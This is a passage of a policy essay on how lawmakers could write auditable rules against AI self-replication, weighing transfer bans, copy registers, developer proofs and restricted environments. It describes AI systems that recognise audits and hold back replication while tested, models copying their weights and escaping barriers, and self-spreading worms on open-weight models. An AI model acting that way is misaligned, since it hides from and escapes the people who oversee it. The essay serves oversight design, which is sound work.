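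An audit raises fewer correct alarms when systems behave differently under test. The 99 per cent detection rate probably comes from trials on systems that did not recognise the audit. If half of the 100 replicating systems recognise it and do not replicate while it runs, the audit will find about 50 of them instead of 99, and its results will not show the difference.

### Which rule leaves an answerable question?

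Legislators cannot change which questions are decidable, but they can choose which one the auditor has to answer.

| Rule | Question for the auditor | What settles it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights may leave approved machines | Did any leave? | transfer records | finds a breach after it has happened |
| No copy without permission | Does each copy have a valid approval? | a register, compared with the machines | misses copies on machines nobody inspects |
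| The developer must prove that the system will never copy itself | Is the proof valid, and does it cover the right property? | mechanical checking | nobody can supply such a proof for a large model |
| The system may run only where it cannot copy itself | Does the environment block every route? | inspection, testing and proofs about ordinary software | flaws in the environment, and systems outside it |

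A rule *forbidding an observable action* is the easiest to audit. An auditor can check whether particular files left a building without understanding the model. A monitor can also block the transfer if it can recognise the files. Because an agent might compress or divide them, a rule against any large unapproved transfer is easier to enforce than one against transferring weights, though it also stops more legitimate work. Neither rule covers an agent that sends out only its scaffold and prompt.

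*Requiring permission to copy* suits companies that start and stop copies all day. The EU code already covers much of this for unreleased models. Signatories must keep a secure register of every device and location where the parameters are stored, and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. Permission for a control program to run up to 50 copies in one data centre is easy to check, but permission for an agent to start "as many copies as the task needs" would cover a worm. An approval should therefore specify how many copies may exist, where they may run, and whether they may make copies themselves.

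A register also matters if a system has to be shut down. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports a recommendation that a system that crosses a red line should be terminated immediately, "including all copies". An auditor can confirm that each known copy has stopped, but can't establish by searching that no unknown copy exists. That requires complete records of where copies went.

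*Requiring proof from the developer* reverses the burden of proof. IDAIS wants developers to show that their systems will not cross the red lines, for example through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specifies that they must demonstrate this to domestic authorities. The three forms of evidence differ greatly in what they establish. Evaluations show what a system did in the tests. A quantitative guarantee, such as that the system copies itself in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, holds only under the assumed conditions. A mathematical proof can cover every input.

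Regulators could require a mathematical proof about the scaffold, which is ordinary software. A developer might prove, for example, that the scaffold rejects every command that would write outside one folder or open a network connection. The proof would hold whatever text the model produced, so nobody would have to predict the model's behaviour. This is more promising than requiring a proof about the weights, which would amount to a ban on large models, or accepting any evaluation, which would add little to ordinary testing.

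*Restricting the environment* extends this idea to the whole computer. The EU code mentions limits on output rates as one way to protect unreleased weights. The compressed Qwen model that spread in Palisade's experiments took up about 119 gigabytes. If a data centre let only one gigabyte a day leave a machine, sending the model out would take about 119 days, whatever the model did. Better compression would shorten this, but the limit would still give the operator time to notice.

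Such a limit does not stop a prompt of a few kilobytes, or an agent that has another machine download a public model. It also depends on the barrier working, and OpenAI's models got through theirs. But a barrier is a fixed piece of engineering that an auditor can inspect, and the auditor can require several independent barriers so that a single flaw does not allow an escape.

Restrictions on a company's data centre don't affect a model that is already on other people's devices. Nolan notes that no company controls where open-weight models run, and that Anthropic expects a worm built on small open-weight models to spread slowly but be hard to eradicate. Whoever releases such a worm is unlikely to ask for permission or submit a proof. The environment that matters is then every television box and home router that such a model could reach. The useful rules are ordinary security rules that require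 the manufacturers of these devices to protect them with a login and supply updates.
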